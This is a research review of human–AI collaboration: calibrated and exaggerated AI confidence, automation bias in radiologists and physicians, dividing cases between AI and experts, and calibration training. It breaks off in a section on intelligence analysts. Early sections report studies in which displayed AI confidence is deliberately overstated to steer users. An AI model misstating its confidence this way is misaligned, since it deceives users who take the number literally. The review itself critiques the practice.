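If people give good advice too little weight, an adviser could correct for this by sounding surer than it is. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this idea on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes from census data. Each question had two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their mark. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which stood in for an AI's. It was roughly calibrated, and participants knew it was right about 80% of the time.

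People changed their mark in only about half of the cases. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict when people would move and how far, and then searched for the display of confidence that would make the predicted final answers most accurate. The displayed confidence followed the formula

displayed log-odds = α × true log-odds + β

where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the recommended answer is right. The recommendation itself never changes. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, advice that deserves 60% appears as 80%, and advice that deserves 90% appears as 96%. Nothing appears below 73%.

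The search favoured overstatement, and experiments with new participants broadly supported that result. Among 100 people in Britain, exaggerated advice raised final accuracy more than honest advice did, by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement was statistically significant across the American and British participants combined.

A second argument draws on prospect theory, which describes how people make risky choices and holds that they treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. By one standard formula, people act on a stated 90% as if it were about 79%. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) therefore adjusted the probabilities they displayed so that people should perceive the true values, showing an 80% chance as roughly 90%. They tested this with 150 people deciding whether to cancel an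 outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and with 175 deciding on loans.

Nizri and colleagues found that ordinary calibration changed neither people's trust in the model nor how closely their decisions followed its predictions. Adjusting the calibrated probabilities in line with prospect theory made decisions follow the predictions more closely but did not change trust. Ordinary calibration could still be useful, since the original models were only about six to nine points off and participants saw only 20 cases. Following the predictions more closely is an improvement only if people were following the model too little, and the study did not report whether decisions got better.

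These displays may suit the average person, but they mislead anyone who takes the number literally. One could defend them as honest, because if a listener hears "90%" as 80%, an adviser who wants her to believe 80% should say "90%". That defence works only if everyone mishears by the same amount. Suppose a user who takes the number literally is rightly 70% sure of her answer, and the AI should be only 60% confident in the other answer. She should normally keep her own, but if the display shows 80%, she will probably switch.

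Some decisions also depend on the probability itself. A dermatologist who would order a biopsy at a 5% risk of cancer needs the true number. Users may also eventually learn that the displayed probabilities are exaggerated and discount them further. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead users, that nobody can model each individual perfectly, and that they assumed people would not adapt. They say their method is not yet suitable for practical use.

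The benefit of exaggeration also depends on the adviser being much better than the person. In the final experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the advice was right 90% of the time for paintings and 87% for cities, while earlier participants working alone were right 64% and 71% of the time. Accuracy improved less for sarcasm and incomes, where the advice was closer to people's own level. In the study by Li and colleagues, the AI was right 70% of the time and people alone about 65%, and an overstatement of ten points did harm. Exaggeration makes people follow an adviser more in general but doesn't help them choose when to follow it, so someone has to know in advance that they are following it too little.

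### Confidence that fits the user's own

Whether people follow advice depends on their own confidence as well as the adviser's. In the staged puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the odds that someone would switch to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% for each extra point of initial confidence on the five-point scale. The AI's confidence is therefore most useful if it helps users weigh their own answer against the AI's, and ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee that.

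Suppose a user is 80% sure on half of the questions and 60% sure on the other half, and is right that often. The AI states 70% confidence on every question. It is right on 90% of the questions where she is 80% sure and on 50% of the rest, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. She sensibly keeps her own answer when she is 80% sure and takes the AI's when she is 60% sure. She gets 80% right in the first half and 50% in the second, an average of 65%, although she and the AI would each have scored 70% alone.

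The AI could avoid this by stating its true accuracy, 90% on the first half and 50% on the second, unlike the exaggerated displays. She would then follow it on the first half, keep her own answers on the second, and score 75%.

Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez have argued that the fit between an AI's confidence and the user's own limits how much any rational user can gain from the AI's confidence. In an experiment they reported in 2025, 703 people played a card game with an AI's help and did better when its confidence fitted their own more closely. Adjusting the AI's probabilities so that they were calibrated at each level of the player's confidence also improved results. To make this adjustment, a chatbot would have to know how sure the user is before it answers. It could ask, but many users would find that tedious for everyday questions.

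### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, asks a model to express uncertainty when doing so would or should change what the user does, and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. It ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a confident wrong answer below both a hedged wrong one and no answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks the model to be calibrated in its uncertainty and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. That rules out deliberate exaggeration, even where it would make users more accurate.

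The experiments support the basic aim. Users respond to expressions of doubt, and in Li and colleagues' study, an AI that overstated or understated its confidence made people less accurate. OpenAI's condition that uncertainty should matter to the user also fits the evidence that a standard warning on every answer achieves little. A hedge on every answer would probably be no more effective, since it wouldn't help users tell which answers to doubt.

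The evidence that users will make better decisions is weaker. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge which answers were right, but did not make their own answers more accurate. Ordinary words are also imprecise. In that study, the cut-offs that worked best assigned "somewhat sure" to confidence between 65% and 75% for GPT-3.5, but between 50% and 60% for the small GPT-4o. A model that follows its instructions could therefore still give a user the wrong impression. A percentage would be easier to check against the outcome.

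## Does professional expertise protect against wrong AI advice, and how should the two judgements be combined?

Pilots and plant operators worked with automated advice long before doctors did. Researchers who studied them used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow such advice despite conflicting evidence. In one aviation study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle. Following a false alarm in this way is an error of commission, as distinct from an error of omission, in which someone misses a fault because no alarm sounded.

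Lay users follow a chatbot's wrong answers partly because they can't judge the content. A professional can, so she should be harder to mislead.

### Radiologists given wrong readings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. What they took for a new AI product suggested a rating each time. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to make the system credible, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the shares that radiologists rated correctly:

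| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare the radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Part of each drop in accuracy comes from losing a correct suggestion.

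The radiologists also rejected correct suggestions. At these rates, the inexperienced group, who look most gullible in the table, would get about 62% of the last 40 mammograms right, less than the 70% they would get by copying every AI suggestion. The very experienced group would get about 71%.

A smaller study found that wrong AI advice had no measurable effect on very experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans of brain arteries, once with AI and once without. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group are too few to rule out a modest effect on the very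 experienced readers.

Errors of omission may be harder for an expert to catch, because the lack of an AI flag affects where she looks, and her expertise is little use if she doesn't look at the tumour. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade press, describes a study in which the AI missed cancers. The median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

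AI advice can also change how a doctor manages a patient without changing how she reads the image. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents read breast images alongside risk estimates, some of which were wrong. When the estimate was wrong but residents chose the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. A study that recorded only the category would have missed these errors.

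### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

Training in AI doesn't fully protect physicians from wrong advice either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied automation bias in physicians using GPT-4o. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each received six written cases and could consult the model. They were randomly assigned to see either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors planted in them. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

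That difference shows that errors are harmful, but not how much of the harm comes from bias, because even a perfectly rational physician does worse with a worse adviser. A comparison with unaided work is better evidence. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes one among 223 health professionals. Right AI advice made a correct decision about ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the unaided level.

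*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a way to reduce automation bias. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three cases. The treatment group learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on averaged ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

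The traffic light is more than a nudge, because it adds three more advisers' opinions on the case. It may work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors, so other models could probably spot them easily, but those models may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself.

Expertise also reduces how much a doctor can gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language models' suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

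### Good advice that clinicians ignored

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to a language model and left others with conventional resources. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians who had access to it gained little of its advantage.

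Written cases favour the model, because someone has already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts. Later trials were a little more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care, and other work suggesting larger benefits when physicians had AI training or the model was part of a collaborative workflow.

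*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini) provides the broadest evidence of under-reliance. It pools six studies in which more than 300 clinicians read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy recordings. The clinicians answered alone, then saw advice from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 3.5 points on average (the paper's summary gives 2). When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

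The pooled figures imply that clinicians whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer roughly a third of the time, and that those whose first answer was right switched to the AI's wrong answer about a sixth of the time. These rates are close to the 34% and 20% in the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, so as a group these professionals treated advice much as other people do.

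The order of events may partly explain why Dratsch and colleagues found so much more acceptance of wrong advice than Cabitza and colleagues did. Cabitza's clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while Dratsch's radiologists rated the mammograms with the AI's suggestion already in front of them, just after seeing it be right ten times in a row. The tasks and the clinicians also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it matches the contrast between lay people who answer first and those who ask a chatbot straight away.

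### When two judgements are better than one

Hospitals often justify giving doctors AI advice by saying that each will catch the other's mistakes. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on this. A large 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone also cast doubt on it. Across 106 experiments, people with AI help usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. The experiments predate most of today's models, so the result is now mainly historical.

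A combination of a person's and an AI's judgements is called complementary if it is better than either judgement alone. This requires the person and the AI to make different errors, and some way of telling which is right.

Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand. An expert is 80% sure of one of them, and she is right 80% of the time when she says so. An AI that is right 70% of the time chooses the other, and their errors are independent. The odds on her answer start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The AI would disagree with her 30% of the time if she were right and 70% of the time if she were wrong, so its disagreement multiplies the odds by 30/70:

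4 × 30/70 = 1.71

Odds of 1.71 to 1 correspond to 63%. She should keep her answer and be less sure of it. Now suppose the AI claims 90% confidence and she believes it:

4 × 10/90 = 0.44

By that estimate, her answer has a 31% chance of being right, so she switches. But the AI is still right only 70% of the time, so her first answer actually had a 63% chance. Over 100 such disagreements, switching leaves her with 37 right answers instead of 63.

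Her own overconfidence can do similar harm. If she is right only 65% of the time when she says 80%, the chance that her answer is right after the disagreement is 44%. She should switch, but if she calculates from 80%, she will keep her answer.

It is a strong assumption that an expert and an AI make errors independently. Both may miss a disease because it is rare, or misread the same blurred image. In the next table, their accuracy stays at 80% and 70%, and only how often they are both wrong changes.

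| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 64 |
| Only the expert right | 24 | 16 |
| Only the AI right | 14 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 14 |
| Expert right when they disagree | 63% | 73% |
| Right when they agree | 90% | 82% |
| Best possible score from choosing between them | 94 | 86 |

When an expert and an AI tend to make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, and the AI adds less useful information when it disagrees with an expert who is more accurate than it is. An expert who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident.

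The expert also can't reach the best possible scores without further information. If she is always 80% sure and the AI always 70%, she should never switch to the AI's answer, so she gains nothing from the 14 questions only the AI gets right. Suppose instead she is 95% sure on half the questions and 65% sure on the rest, and is right at those rates. She should then keep her answers in the first half and take the AI's in the second. That gives her 82.5%, which is better than either alone, and the gain comes entirely from knowing when she is unsure.

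### Trivia experts and their AI teammates

Clinicians and AI can be more accurate together than either is alone. In the spinal X-ray study that Cabitza and colleagues pooled, the AI was less accurate than the average clinician, but clinicians still improved by about nine points after seeing its advice. That study had only seven clinicians and 12 images.

A larger gain appeared in trivia tournaments. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players competed in nine teams. Their AI teammates were drafted from 16 systems that outside participants had built from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

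| Answers to these questions | Right |
|---|---|
| Human players, first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AIs on each question, chosen with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Final team answer | 81.7% |

At least one of the three sources had the right answer to 81.2% of the questions. The teams scored slightly higher than that because they sometimes worked out an answer that none of the three had proposed. When the humans were wrong and only one AI was right, they usually believed the right one. This is easier in trivia than in radiology, since a player who can't recall a name may still recognise it when she reads it.

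Gor and colleagues also made complementarity more likely by commissioning questions on which humans and AI systems would have different weaknesses. Players earned no points for their first answers, so they may not have tried their hardest before they saw the AIs' answers.

The AIs' confidence scores were almost useless for settling disagreements. Teams that relied on them were right 52.3% of the time. Different people had built the systems, so a confidence score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question were more helpful.

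Teams had the most trouble correcting errors that an AI shared. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the humans and the other gave the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but siding with two sources against one is often sensible when you know nothing else about them. The mistake is to treat the agreeing AI as fully independent evidence when it may have made the same error for the same reason.

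### When experts hand over the decision

The tournaments also tested delegation, where people let an AI act before seeing its answer. On buzzer questions, the AI could answer for the team by itself. A wrong answer lost the team points and barred the whole team from answering that question. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game.

Recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted an AI, and teams muted more on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Muting helped eight of the nine teams. Those eight gained 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost points its AIs would have won.

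9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late. Much of that delay is unavoidable, since a team has to see an AI fail before it has a reason to mute it. The 18% that came too early are more clearly mistakes. On average, those teams muted the AI almost ten questions too soon in a 20-question game, often after a few early errors.

Teams got better with practice at choosing between the AIs' answers. When the two AIs disagreed, teams chose the right one 27% of the time in the early rounds and 75% in later rounds. Teams learned the right answer after each question, which is feedback few doctors get.

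### Show, sort or separate

An organisation can settle in advance who decides. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways to use AI in breast screening. It can advise the radiologist while she reads, sort the examinations by expected risk before she reads them, or replace one of the two radiologists who read each examination independently. More generally, an organisation can show the AI's assessment to the expert, let the AI decide some cases and pass on the rest, or keep the two judgements separate and combine them by a rule.

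There are far too many possible designs to test each one. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, get around this by measuring a single curve. They show people the AI's probability x that a statement is true, and record how often people then classify the statement correctly. They call this share V(x). For each statement, the designer compares three numbers:

- V(x), the expected accuracy if a person sees x and decides
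- x, the expected accuracy of automatically answering "true"
- 1 − x, the expected accuracy of automatically answering "false"

The best design uses whichever is largest. The same curve also predicts how accurate people will be if they see less detail. If the AI reports only "likely true" for a group of statements whose average probability is 80%, people's accuracy on them should be V(80%), assuming they respond only to the probability a message conveys and not to its wording or the particular cases behind it. If V curves upwards, like a bowl, hiding detail can only reduce accuracy, so the designer should show people the exact probability.

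Agarwal and colleagues measured the curve by paying 1,501 Americans to judge 30 statements each from a Wikipedia-based database. Participants could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and its probabilities were corrected to make them calibrated. When its probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, clearly improving on the AI. When its probability was above 69% or below 33%, they would have done better by copying it. The curve was roughly bowl-shaped.

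So the best design lets the AI decide the statements it is sure about and gives people the rest, along with the AI's probability. Agarwal and colleagues then tested this design and four others on about 2,000 new participants. The prediction for each design comes from the first group's curve, except the one for "exact probability shown", which is that group's own accuracy.

| Design | Predicted | Measured |
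|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the exact probability shown | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with one of three levels shown | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its help | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability shown | 75.1% | 74.9% |

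The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the cases was therefore slightly more accurate than either the AI alone or people who saw its advice on every case. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, a difference well within chance, because a probability close to 50% gives them little information.

Dividing the cases also saved time. When people decided every case with the exact probability shown, they spent an average of 45 seconds on each statement. When the AI decided the high-confidence cases, the average fell to between 16 and 20 seconds, counting the automated statements as zero.

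Combining the two judgements by a statistical rule would have scored 75.3%, hardly better than dividing the cases. The people whose answers went into the rule had already seen the AI's probability, so this doesn't quite test keeping the judgements separate. On the visual puzzles of Cohen and colleagues, a simple rule did considerably better than the people it was compared with, so a rule's value probably depends on how badly people combine the evidence themselves.

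When sorting leaves a radiologist with only the riskier examinations, they see cancer more often than usual and may unknowingly start to call more images suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues dealt with the equivalent problem by telling people what share of the remaining statements was true.

### Overconfident amateurs and distrustful radiologists

People who saw the AI's probability gave it too little influence. They might have undervalued the AI, or they might have overvalued what they knew themselves. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two by estimating how people combine their own evidence with the AI's:

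final log-odds = a × own log-odds + b × AI's log-odds

When the two sources are independent and calibrated, as in the worked example, both weights should be 1. The lay fact-checkers gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. In an earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues, professional radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87 and the AI's only 0.26.

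Applying these weights to the worked example would leave the expert overconfident. She starts 80% confident, the AI disagrees with 70% confidence, and she should end at 63%. With the radiologists' weights she would end at 73%. With the lay fact-checkers' weights she would end at 82%, more confident than she was before the AI disagreed with her.

If the AI reports 90% confidence, the two sets of weights leave her 65% and 61% confident in her own answer, so she keeps it in both cases. This protects her when the AI overstates its confidence, but when the 90% is accurate, her answer is wrong 69% of the time.

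Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. If so, the amateurs mainly need to judge their own accuracy better, and the radiologists need better evidence about the AI's accuracy. The two studies involved different tasks, so the contrast may not be due to expertise.

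### Should an expert be able to overrule a better AI?

Letting people overrule the AI already cost about one point in the fact-checking experiment, since the AI alone scored 73.3% and people who saw its probability scored 72.3%. The cost grows as models improve. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues used their curve to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | Accuracy |
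|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with its probability shown | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | 86.7% |

Letting people make the final decision would lose more than three right answers per 100. The best design would still pass 13.9% of the statements to people, but their judgements would add only 0.3 points. These predictions are for lay people and assume that people would treat Sol's probabilities as they treated GPT-4o's. Some of the database's labels are also wrong or ambiguous, which explained 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors that Agarwal and colleagues checked.

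In medicine, the strongest evidence against letting experts overrule the model is the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which the model alone scored far higher than physicians who were free to use or ignore it. Anyone who defends overruling on grounds of accuracy has to show that experts are mostly right when they do it. In the studies that Cabitza and colleagues pooled, clinicians who overruled the AI were mostly keeping wrong answers.

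A model that is accurate on a test can still become poorly calibrated when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat a different population. If the model decides alone whenever it is confident, its confident errors would then go unreviewed. Doctors make different mistakes from one another, so a second opinion can catch an error. A single model that replaced them would repeat the same mistake everywhere, and a second model trained on similar data might repeat it too.

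Doctors may also lose the skill they need to notice such failures. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI that highlights growths, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign AI at random, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods may explain some of the fall. Automating the easy cases could make the problem worse, because experts would see few ordinary cases to compare with the unusual ones.

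Accountability is a weaker reason for letting experts overrule the AI. Patients may reasonably want a named person who can explain a decision. But a doctor who signs whatever the AI recommends only appears to offer this, and an organisation can take responsibility without her, as the Canadian tribunal required Air Canada to do for its chatbot. The harder problem is that if a hospital investigates only the doctors who departed from the AI's advice, doctors will learn to follow it even when they can see that it is wrong.

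These objections support keeping experts involved, but they don't require giving experts the last word on every case. The case for letting an expert overrule the AI is strongest when the AI's confidence is low or when she has information it lacked, such as what the patient told her that morning. For the remaining cases, a hospital could have experts read a random sample without seeing the AI's answer, which would keep them in practice and show whether the AI was getting worse. If an AI decided 8,600 of 10,000 scans a year, a 5% sample would be 430 scans, enough to detect a doubling of its error rate from 5% to 10%, provided the hospital eventually learns the true diagnoses.

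## Does calibration training work?

The lay fact-checkers lost accuracy mainly by overrating their own knowledge, and calibration training aims to correct this kind of mistake. People answer many questions, say how sure they are, and then see how their confidence compares with their results. This training usually reduces overconfidence. It is less clear whether it teaches people which of their answers to doubt, and they need to know that when an AI disagrees with them.

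### What a course contains

Hubbard Decision Research sells a three- to four-hour online course that contains most of the usual elements of calibration training. Kelly and Mandel tested it on intelligence analysts. Trainees judge whether statements are true, such as "Mars is farther from Earth than Venus", and give a confidence between 50% (a guess) and 100%. They also estimate quantities, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, by giving a range they are 90% sure contains the answer.

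A trainee whose confidence averages 75% on 20 statements should get about 15 right. If she also gives 20 ranges with 90% confidence in each, about 18 should contain the answer. If she gets only 10 statements right, or only 10 ranges contain the answer, she is probably overconfident.

Trainees then learn ways to question their first answers, such as the equivalent-bet test. A trainee who says she is 80% sure that a statement is true imagines that she can win $1,000 either by betting on her answer or by spinning a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If she would rather spin the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her confidence. If she would rather bet on her answer, she should raise it. She repeats this until she has no preference. For a range, she tests each end separately against a wheel that pays out 95% of the time, and moves that end outwards if she prefers the wheel.

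The bet makes a person's stated confidence match how sure she feels, but it doesn't test whether that feeling is justified. Someone who feels 90% sure and is right 70% of the time will have no preference between betting on her answer and taking a 90% chance of winning the same prize.

The other technique is the premortem, from the psychologist Gary Klein. The trainee assumes that her answer is wrong, thinks of plausible reasons why, and adjusts her confidence or her range. For instance, she might notice that she knows very little about Toronto and widen her range for its population.

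Trainees take six tests with 200 questions in all. After each test they see the right answers (outcome feedback) and a comparison of their expected and actual results (performance feedback).

A single test of 20 statements is too short to judge one person. Trainees are told they are not yet calibrated if their expected and actual scores differ by more than two. A perfectly calibrated person who is 75% sure of every answer would fail this check about one time in five by chance, and might then adjust confidence levels that were already accurate.

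### Feedback and subject teaching

In 1980 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported one of the most intensive experiments on calibration training. According to *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000), participants completed 11 sessions of 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions. After each session, they received their scores and a graph of their accuracy at each level of confidence, and discussed these with a researcher for five to ten minutes.

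The participants' calibration clearly improved, and most of the improvement seems to have come from the first session. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that one intensive session was enough. But the training did not improve discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This would make sense if the participants had learned only that they were overconfident. People can learn that from a single graph, but they can't use the graph to work out which of their answers are wrong.

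Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had also tried teaching people the subject matter. In a 1977 experiment, they showed some people samples of European and American handwriting, then asked everyone to tell the two apart. People who had seen the samples got 71% right, and the others got 51%, which is close to guessing. Calibration improved too, but they attributed this to the hard–easy effect, since the teaching had made the task easier.

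Stone and Opel compared calibration feedback with teaching about the subject. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. Half the slides were hard and half easy. After 100 slides, one group received a graph of their calibration and a few minutes of personal advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities. Another group heard a 30-minute lecture on the four periods, and a third did an unrelated task. Then everyone judged 100 new slides.

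| Before → after | No training | Calibration feedback | Art lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard slides** | | | |
| Accuracy | 58% → 60% | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 19 → 17 | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 |
| Brier score | 0.286 → 0.273 | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| **Easy slides** | | | |
| Accuracy | 75% → 79% | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 5 → 2 | 4 → −2 | 4 → 11 |
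| Brier score | 0.175 → 0.153 | 0.187 → 0.176 | 0.177 → 0.152 |

Feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. The students' average confidence (accuracy plus overconfidence) fell by about six points on the hard slides and four on the easy ones. This helped on the hard slides, where they had been far too confident, but left them slightly underconfident on the easy ones.

The lecture helped students tell the periods apart, but on the easy slides it raised their confidence more than their accuracy. On the hard slides, confidence rose from about 75% to 90% and accuracy rose by about as much, so overconfidence didn't fall, though it should have as the task became easier. Perhaps the students had learned a few typical features of each period and treated them as more decisive than they were.

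The lecture nevertheless improved the Brier score on the hard slides by 0.054, compared with 0.034 for the feedback. Decision-makers might therefore do better with an overconfident student who heard the lecture than with one who received the feedback, because they can correct for known overconfidence but not for missing knowledge of art.

Stone and Opel's whole experiment took about two hours, so it can't show whether either benefit lasts. On a broader measure of calibration, the students who received the feedback also did not improve significantly more than the students without training.

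### A year of political forecasts

The Good Judgment Project provides the best evidence that the effect of calibration training can last. The project was a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran to improve predictions of world events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. One question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date.

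The researchers randomly chose who would receive about an hour of online training before making any forecasts. The training explained probabilities, warned against both overconfidence and excessive caution, and included a test with confidence ratings and feedback. It also taught forecasting methods: checking how often similar events had happened, averaging several estimates, and using statistical models when they suited the question. Separately, they assigned some people to work alone and others to online teams of about 15.

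| | Average confidence | Forecasts that proved right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

According to the paper's summary, overconfidence was about 3% across the tournament, and training and teamwork together reduced it to about 1%. Among people working alone, training halved overconfidence. Most of that reduction came from a 1.4-point drop in confidence, while accuracy rose by 0.8 points. Teamwork mainly improved accuracy.

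The benefit of training did not fade during the forecasting year. Moore and colleagues write that in earlier studies, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's, improvements weakened over time and carried over poorly to other tasks. But the project gave everyone, trained or not, regular Brier scores and a ranking. This feedback may have reminded people of what they had learned, so the result doesn't show that the benefit of an hour of training would last a year in an office that doesn't score forecasts. Practice alone did little, since people with two or three years of forecasting were no better calibrated than newcomers.

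Training also failed to remove overconfidence among forecasters who were certain or nearly certain. Forecasters said they were absolutely certain in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of these came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made at 95% confidence. In all four groups, accuracy dropped as confidence neared certainty. Many of the worst cases were highly confident forecasts made soon after a question opened.

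In each of the tournament's four years, trained people who forecast alone had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than untrained ones. Reducing average overconfidence can explain very little of this improvement. Someone who says 65% every time and is right 60.7% of the time has a Brier score of about 0.24. The gap adds only 0.043², or about 0.002, to that score, so removing it would improve the score by less than 1%. The rest of the improvement must come from better judgment of which outcomes are likely, or from correcting errors in confidence that cancel out in the average.

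Much of the improvement seems likely to come from better forecasting. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could record which of the taught principles they had used, and those who compared the event with similar past events were more accurate. This is only a correlation, but checking how often governments have fallen in similar crises does give a forecaster information about the next one. In the first year, a separate course on imagining different scenarios improved Brier scores by 11%, compared with 10% for the course on probabilities. An organisation that buys such training may therefore get most of the benefit from the parts that teach people how to forecast.

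Shorter training may also help a little. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice tested an app on 153 business students, who each made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training took less than half an hour, and it modestly reduced overconfidence and modestly improved calibration and Brier scores. The training was not about football, so the result suggests its lessons can carry over to a new subject. The researchers call the study a proof of concept because the effect was small and they don't yet know how the app produced it.

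### Seventy intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel's study shows that a single test can be an incomplete measure of calibration training. Their 70 Canadian intelligence analysts gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities and judged 20 statements about which of two cities was larger. About a week later they took the commercial course, which used general-knowledge questions on many subjects. A couple of days after that, they answered new city questions of both kinds.

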